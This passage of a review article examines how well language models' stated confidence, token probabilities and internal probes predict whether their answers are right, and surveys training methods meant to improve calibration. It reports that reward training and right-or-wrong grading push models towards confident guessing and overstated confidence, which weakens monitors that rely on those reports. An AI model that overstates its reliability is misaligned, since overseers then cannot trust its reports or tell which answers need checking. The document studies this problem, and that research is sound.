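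The audit tests learned return distributions as reports of risk because, as Prasad points out, people use them that way to explain what an agent is doing, choose cautious actions, and provide safety signals in work on autonomous driving. The algorithms may not have been designed for this purpose. They became popular because learning a distribution improves the average score, and that benefit doesn't require an accurate spread.

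Some variants aim directly at calibration. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) adjusts the intervals of an existing return predictor until they contain the desired share of returns. At a target of 90%, its intervals had better coverage and length than those of an earlier method, and it also outperformed an approach that estimated the distribution from simulated runs. The method addresses the kind of failure seen on HalfCheetah. Prasad lists it among those that might behave differently from the audited agents, but does not test whether its intervals would identify the safer of two actions.

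## How often are language models right when they say they are sure?

A language model's confidence is easy to check on questions with known answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Models are far too confident on hard questions and often not confident enough on easy ones. Tests from the second half of 2026 mostly show the same pattern, although some models' stated confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to be useful.

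### Early results and the effect of feedback training

Early work was fairly encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could estimate the probability that their own answers were true. These estimates became better calibrated when the prompt included more examples. The same year, Lin and colleagues trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a model for a probability could produce useful estimates, but that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers serve as the reward, made models systematically overconfident.

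Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why training for reward would harm token probabilities. A language model first learns by predicting text. Suppose that for a certain kind of question the answer is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of p. The average prediction loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at p = 0.7, so this training favours a calibrated probability. Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for each right answer. Its expected reward is

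$$R(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards answering A every time, with a token probability near 100%, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

Measurements by Xie and colleagues on five open models fit this account. Averaged over seven tasks, each model's confidence score had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81, so the scores ranked answers reasonably well. Calibration was worse, with an average ECE between 0.11 and 0.26, because the scores bunched near 0 and 1. Michael and colleagues suggest that stated confidence could go wrong for a different reason. If people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their ratings may teach a model to report more confidence than it should.

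*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues used six question sets, four of which were ordinary quizzes: true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On the science and reading questions, which they mostly got right, all but the smallest model were underconfident. In a fifth set, the models judged answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them deliberately false, and gave these answers too much credit.

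The nine-point average gap therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and a harder mix would have produced a larger gap. The researchers also dropped every question that any of the models had failed to answer in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the models tended to give unusable answers to the hardest puzzles, the published figures understate the problem.

Quizzes differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the same team built LifeEval, which varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. If $q_i$ is the chance that a person aged i dies at that age, then for someone who has reached age a, a guess of k is within r years with probability

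$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. Because p is known, the researchers can compare each stated confidence with the true probability rather than with a single right or wrong answer.

When guesses had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability averaged 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Widening the window raised the true probability by 82 points but the stated confidence by only 46. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too weakly to difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

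In an ordinary quiz, this could happen because the model can't tell which questions are hard. That explanation is weaker for LifeEval, where the question shows how narrow the window is. If the life tables were in the models' training data, the task should have been easier.

The average also does not show the large difference between the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the six ordinary chat models.

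| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Confidence a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The hard-easy slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable probability of being right. For a model whose guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, with confidence that averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty.

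The two groups guessed about equally well, so the difference comes almost entirely from their confidence. The correlation of 0.94 shows that the reasoning models did not get their low ECE by always reporting the same confidence.

The improvement may not be due to reasoning, because the two groups also differed in size and age. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Confidence Bench by running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at the standard level and 0.076 at high effort, differences no larger than the variation between runs. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.117 between low and standard effort, then stayed about the same. Some reasoning may help, but the extra effort made little difference in this test.

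Because of the hard-easy effect, no fixed correction will work for monitoring. Subtracting nine points from every confidence report would fix the average in the 11-model study, but it would make the reports on easy questions less accurate and leave most of the error on hard questions uncorrected. A correction fitted on easy questions would also fail on hard ones, which are usually the ones that matter for monitoring.

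### Separating good confidence from good answers

Confidence Bench put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for choosing one of the four options at random and always reporting 25%:

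$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the table compares each score with the one the model would get if its stated confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy. The table covers six models that answered every question, and one human volunteer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
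| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

The two leaders have the same score, but Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers to trust. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models that did worse than random guessing, yet its reports improved on a constant forecast. For Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite, each model's average accuracy would have been a better forecast than its reports. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's reports were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy hardly varied with them.

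The volunteer's result is weak evidence about people in general, because it comes from one person who answered the questions in a single session, with internet access and one minute per question. It does show that good calibration is possible on this task, since the volunteer's ECE of 0.053 was lower than any model's.

On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models usually reported 25% confidence, as they should if they were guessing, but they were right far more often than that. The volunteer was right 28% of the time. Perhaps the answer options contained clues that helped the models choose without raising their reported confidence. Underconfidence is fairly harmless to a monitor, which would only check some answers that didn't need it.

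Successive versions of Claude Opus gave better confidence estimates, with Brier scores falling from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103. But Flash-Lite did much worse than the two Gemini 2.5 models in the test, even though it belongs to a newer generation. An operator who switches to a newer or cheaper model therefore has to measure calibration again.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two kinds of report on the same questions. Their main tests used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer with a single token, recorded the probability of its chosen answer, and then asked it how confident it was. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, both reports were overconfident, but stated confidence was much worse.

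| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability. Llama's token probabilities were almost calibrated, so they reflected uncertainty that its stated confidence did not. On four easier tests, the token probabilities' advantage in calibration mostly disappeared, and which of the two measures was better calibrated varied from case to case.

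Michael and colleagues found nearly the opposite in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. The results probably differ because the teams measured token probabilities at different points. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured them before the model had written any reasoning. In the 11-model study, most prompts asked the model to reason in writing before it answered. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however poor the reasoning was. The token probability then shows only that the answer matches the preceding text. Michael and colleagues recognise this problem and treat their comparison with caution.

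Xie and colleagues offer a way to get a token probability for longer answers. After the model has answered, they ask "Is this answer correct?" and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

On mathematics and trivia questions, this number had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the model and the task. That is good enough to help choose which answers to check when token probabilities are available.

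### Wording, missing numbers and scoring rules

A monitor can only use a stated confidence that it can read. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave every question in five versions that changed the phrasing, the order of the instructions, the examples, the answer format or the framing. With one paraphrase, they could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment test and 0.6% on a news test. With most other wordings, they could extract one at least 80% of the time. Averaging over all the wordings would have made the model look moderately reliable and hidden this failure.

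Wording had less effect on whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1, all five models were still overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and for four of them the result changed by less than 0.10.

How researchers handle missing confidence numbers can also change the result. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 80 questions and gets 72 right, then gives no readable number on another 20 and gets only 5 right. If the evaluator drops those 20, calibration looks perfect, even though they contain 15 of the model's 23 errors and the monitor has no estimate for any of them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid this by replacing each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. Most of the refusals in Confidence Bench came from models that declined to quote copyrighted books, and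 GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, at 18.7%. Karmakar and Chatterjee instead exclude any combination of model, test and wording that yields readable numbers less than 80% of the time. These different rules make calibration figures hard to compare across studies.

Confidence taken from token probabilities can also be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.06, gives B 0.02, and puts the rest on words such as "The" that might begin a sentence. Its confidence in A is 6% if the evaluator uses the raw probability, and 0.06/0.08 = 75% if the evaluator counts only valid answers. Researchers report results from both definitions as ECE. In the tests by Karmakar and Chatterjee, the choice of definition changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

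The evaluator can also misjudge the answers. One grading program read only the first character of each reply, so when a prompt asked for written reasoning, it marked most right answers wrong. Average accuracy on a science test appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Grading the final answer instead recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Comparing the models' confidence with the faulty marks would have made the models look far too confident.

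### Models from the second half of 2026

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) also reports the hard-easy pattern, in tests of six leading models. The main test had 41 questions about invented financial documents, which the models searched with software tools. In the easier version, the folder they searched held only the relevant files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was at least 90% confident in all 123 of its answers (three per question). Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better in the 90–100% range, where its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. In the 80–89% range, though, only 13 of its 20 answers were right.

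The practical difference is clearer in the harder version, which buried the relevant files among others. Suppose a reviewer checks every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. This filter would be useful for Fable 5, since the reviewer would check 37 of the 118 answers that came with a number and catch 14 of the 23 wrong ones. It would be nearly useless for GPT-5.6-sol, since the reviewer would check only five of 123 answers and catch four of 26 errors.

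Several models became underconfident on an easier quiz, which asked them to read values from pictures of charts and tables. Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 89.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was right 96.1% of the time with an average confidence of 89.9%. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, with 84.3% accuracy and 97.8% average confidence.

Sánchez worked alone with a small set of questions, and the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "M" instead of "million". Under the original grades, the six models had stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers in the harder version. A provisional correction lowered that share to about 50%, so confident errors were common either way, but their exact share is uncertain.

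On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on working out an author's age. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right, or were less likely. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number mainly showed which model had produced it. This is a single unusual task, but it shows that a model whose confidence is reliable on factual questions needs separate testing on other kinds of judgement.

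One frontier model greatly overestimated its chances of solving extremely difficult problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but over the following weeks it settled only nine of the 87 conjectures that qualified, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

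The model was much better at ranking the conjectures (AUROC 0.714) than at assigning them probabilities. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, some by related methods, this estimate is rough. The selection also favours overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it has overrated. The result is consistent with the hard-easy effect, although these were long research efforts rather than single answers.

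Developers more often publish how frequently a model declines to answer, which gives less detail than a probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. o4-mini would still rank first on accuracy alone, and OpenAI argues that such rankings reward guessing.

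Progress on this measure has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes a test of factual questions answered without web access. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

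The evidence for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is less direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated small variations on existing work. This finding concerns the model's judgement of research ideas, not probabilities it stated. The detailed results above come from Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and their contemporaries. It is reasonable to expect the hard-easy effect in Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 too, but earlier models differed too much to predict how strong it will be.

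## Does stated confidence reflect what the model knows, and can training make it do so?

A language model's internal activity often gives a better estimate of whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. A monitor can sometimes read that activity directly, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Training can also make stated confidence more accurate, with large gains on tasks like those used in training and uneven gains on others.

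### What the stated number is read from

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to predict a chosen quantity. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted probes to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

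Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, and recorded the share of right answers. They fitted one probe to estimate that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.80 with the real success rates. In separate prompts, they asked the models to rate their confidence without solving the problem, and fitted a second probe to predict those ratings.

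The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. Let a be the accuracy direction and c the stated-confidence direction, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. If the activations h move a distance s along c, the accuracy reading changes by

$$a\cdot(h + s\,c) - a\cdot h = s\,(a\cdot c) = s\cos\theta$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the stated-confidence direction and the accuracy direction stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Moving the model's activations along the confidence direction far enough to turn a low stated confidence into a high one would therefore barely change the accuracy probe's output. The two directions should be much closer if the model derived its stated confidence from the same information the probe uses.

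A near-right angle is weak evidence of separation on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can also give correlated readings if the activations themselves vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore fitted ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence. After they removed the accuracy directions, the activations still explained 96–99% as much of the variance in stated confidence as before. Removing the confidence directions instead left 72–96% of the explained variance in accuracy. The highest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, so the separation is strong but incomplete.

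The wording of the prompt also mattered. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions, one for confidence and one for accuracy, by subtracting the average activations for low cases from those for high cases. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell to −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning can't have caused it, because their prompt asked for the confidence rating before the worked solution. The result favors asking for confidence in a separate step.

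They then tested whether the confidence direction controls stated confidence. Using 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of caution, they calculated how activations differed between high and low stated confidence on the same question. Adding this difference while Mistral-7B was writing raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. They also used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer on each question, which reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

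Steering adds little for a monitor, because the better estimate came from the probe and steering only made the model state it. Anyone with enough access to steer a model could read the probe's estimate instead.

### What a probe proves

A successful probe proves that the activations contain information related to accuracy, but not that the model uses it. Miao and Ungar changed the model's behaviour by steering along the confidence direction, but did not do the same with the accuracy direction.

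A probe does not necessarily measure self-knowledge either. Miao and Ungar's probe read the activations before the model generated an answer, so it could not predict which of the 50 attempts would succeed. It may have detected signs of difficulty that another system could also find in the question's text.

A weak probe result is equally hard to interpret. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear probe to a Qwen model that answered questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.55, while a separate language model trained to judge the same questions and worked answers reached 0.66. The probe had therefore missed something, and a stronger method might have found more than either.

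Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a more general signal of whether a model is on the right track. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They took passages written after the model had worked out the rule, and subtracted its average activations before it satisfied the rule from its average activations afterwards. They call the resulting direction in Qwen3-8B the value axis.

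The axis also applied to competition mathematics. Activations were higher on it when the model reported that its answer was correct, and fell just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning. Steering towards higher value made Qwen3-8B more confident and less likely to change its approach, and steering the other way had the opposite effects. The axis therefore seems to influence both what the model reports and what it does.

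The signal is less closely related to whether the code is actually correct. On 225 programming problems, the average reading was higher for correct solutions than for buggy versions. But shortening all the variable names to single letters, which need not break a program, changed the readings more clearly than real bugs did. The signal apparently depends on how normal the code looks as well as on whether it works.

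Training can also change this signal without changing whether anything is correct. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The signal was highest for the preferred word in 36% of trials, up from 21% before training. When asked to use the word in variable names, these models explained their code less, as they did when steered towards higher value. An operator who relies on an internal signal would need to check it again after any further training.

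### Noticing an error while making it

A probe fitted before the answer can at best estimate how difficult a question is. A monitor that watches a model work should ideally also detect when a particular step goes wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, tested this on four open models, which solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solution, located the first mistake in each of 2,017 faulty solutions.

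At that first mistake, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Theron counted every step from the first mistake onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to be counted as off track. Among steps at the same position, confidence had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561. The step number alone had a higher AUROC, at 0.69 to 0.74.

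The models did recover from errors more often when someone else inserted a low confidence into their solutions. Theron cut off solutions just after the faulty step, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Phi-4 reached the right final answer 24.5% of the time with 10% inserted and 2.0% of the time with 95%. The lower confidence helped the other three models less, raising their accuracy by 3.7 to 10.2 percentage points.

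Inserting doubt after a correct step hurt accuracy. When Llama was told to recheck its work whenever confidence fell below 50%, it reached the right answer 22.8 percentage points less often after an inserted confidence tag of 10% than after one of 95%. Inserting a confidence number therefore helps only if something other than the model's own report can find the errors. The models tested were older ones without training in long reasoning, and newer models may notice more of their mistakes.

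### Signals that do not depend on the model's word

One alternative is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define the self-consistency of an answer a to a question x as the probability that a fresh answer A′ matches it:

$$s(x,a) = \Pr(A' \equiv a \mid x)$$

Self-consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, can be measured without an answer key or access to the model's internals. Across 36 combinations of models and tasks, answers with higher self-consistency were more often right. But a model with a firm false belief will give the same wrong answer every time, so the rate of agreement is not the probability that the answer is correct.

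*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on Qwen3-8B after training it on mathematics. The paper's method, CoCal, trains a small separate network, the "companion", to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The companion learns from the thousands of graded answers that the model already produces during its training. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions, which the companion was not trained on.

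| Signal | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Token probability | 0.172 | 0.843 | 0.559 | 0.717 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| CoCal companion | 0.096 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

CoCal has two versions with slightly different training targets. The figures for mathematics and the AUROC for facts come from one version, and the ECE for facts comes from the other.

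Stated confidence was the worst signal in nearly every respect. On factual questions, the model's answers agreed with each other 63% of the time on average, but only 31% were right, so it often repeated the same mistake. The companion avoided most of this overconfidence, but it ranked factual answers only slightly better than token probabilities did, so its advantage on those questions was mainly in calibration.

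In Ni and colleagues' tests, generating ten answers took 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.37 seconds for one. The companion added about 0.0002 seconds, but it needs the model's activations, which most commercial services do not expose. It also learned more when it was trained throughout the model's training than when it was trained on the finished model alone. An identical companion trained afterwards had an ECE of 0.176 on the factual questions, perhaps because a finished model makes fewer mistakes that the companion can learn from.

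The ranking of signals was similar on a smaller model. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that stated confidence in Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.701, and six linear probes reached between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token they used. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten answers, but this measure counts how many of the ten were correct. A monitor could not use it because it requires the answer key.

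Zollo and colleagues found a way to use agreement without sampling many answers. They generate two answers to each of many unlabelled questions and record only whether they match. Suppose the first answers to 100 questions have token probabilities around 0.9, and the second answer matches in 70 cases. Their method then gives about 70% confidence to any new answer with a similar token probability, and the model has to answer each new question only once.

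This calibrates the report to agreement, and the remaining error depends on how far agreement differs from correctness. If C is the reported confidence, S the self-consistency and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\big|$$

Adding unlabelled questions shrinks only the first term on the right. An operator can't measure the second term without some known answers.

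### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

One plausible cause of poor stated confidence is how developers train and test models. OpenAI compares this to a school exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above 0.

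Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four of them right. Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, even though Model B gave 36 false answers. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, Model B would score 28, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the guess had more than a 50% chance of being right.

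OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of honesty will not solve the problem while most of the influential tests still reward guessing. It would rather change how the existing tests are scored.

The same grading doesn't reward a model for stating an accurate probability. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on the training task rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. On six other question sets, its ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

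### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a simple change that they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence c. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Let q be the true chance that the answer is right. The squared error is the Brier penalty from the first section, which averages q(1 − q) + (c − q)², so the expected reward is

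$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - q(1-q) - (c-q)^2$$
$$= q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states c = q, so an honest report earns q². Because q² grows with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 if the model reports 70%, and about 0.43 if it reports 95%. An answer with a 20% chance earns only 0.04, even with an honest report.

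Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were paid only for calibration, it could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report 0%, and get a perfect score. The choice of scoring rule matters as well. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score, which is also proper, honest reporting would earn

$$q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The expected score is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and about −0.19 for one with a 50% chance of being right, so the model would do better by giving nonsense with 0% confidence than by making a reasonable attempt.

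The derivation shows that accuracy and honesty don't conflict at the optimum, provided the model gains nothing else from misstating its confidence. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum.

### Results on the training task and beyond it

Damani and colleagues took 20,000 questions, removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer from many of them, and trained models on the result. On new questions of this kind, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). Token probabilities from the model trained on correctness alone were badly overconfident, but they separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69.

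On the six other sets of questions, RLCR had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.68. Both were better than those of every alternative tested, including separate classifiers, but the calibration error was seven times as large as on the training task.

Ni and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. Its accuracy on the five mathematics sets was 53.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained only to be correct and paired with CoCal's companion. The RLCR model's ECE on factual questions was 0.354. Ni and colleagues suspect that learning to solve problems and learning to report confidence interfered with each other because both changed the same network. CoCal avoids this by leaving the main model unchanged, so it also does not improve that model's own stated confidence.

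Another obstacle is that models rarely try low numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their answers before such training. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. If it states value i with probability $\pi_i$, training pushes that value up in proportion to

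$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $\bar u$ is the average reward. Suppose the true chance of success is 30% and the model says either 30% or 95%. If it says 30% only once in 100 tries, the push towards that answer is about 16 times weaker than if it said it once in five.

The effect appeared in a model that Wang and colleagues trained with RLCR. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Results improved when they fine-tuned the model before RLCR on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, while AUROC rose by 0.04 on mathematics and 0.02 on other subjects.

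Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask a model for its confidence both before and after it works on a problem, because it has different information at each point. The first number should match the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and tested the second number on mathematics and three other sets of questions.

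The table gives results for the smaller model. The last column is the Brier score of a forecaster that always reports the model's overall accuracy on that test.

| Test | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER | Brier, CALIBER | Brier, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (training task) | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
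| GPQA (hard science) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

CALIBER had the lowest calibration error on all four tests, though its accuracy on mathematics was about one percentage point lower. Its reports beat the constant forecast on mathematics and trivia, but not on hard science or obscure facts. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% of the answers right, a monitor would have had much better probabilities by ignoring the reports and assuming each answer had a 5% chance of being right. The reports were still somewhat useful for ranking those answers.

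The larger model did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.025, an AUROC of 0.731 and a lower Brier score than the constant forecast. On SimpleQA, its ECE was still 0.399. One competing method nearly matched CALIBER's ECE on mathematics (0.023 against 0.022), but its AUROC was only 0.508, against CALIBER's 0.797.

To test whether the choice of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, training the first number on the single answer and the second on the success rate. With the targets swapped, ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar tests for both models. For the larger model on GPQA, it was 0.143 instead of 0.025. But on mathematics, the training task, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028), so testing only on that task could have led them to choose the wrong method.

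### A preregistered failure

Cacioli tried an approach that needs less compute on Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan, including the conditions for stopping. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. To avoid teaching it falsehoods, the plan excluded every question whose most common answer was wrong.

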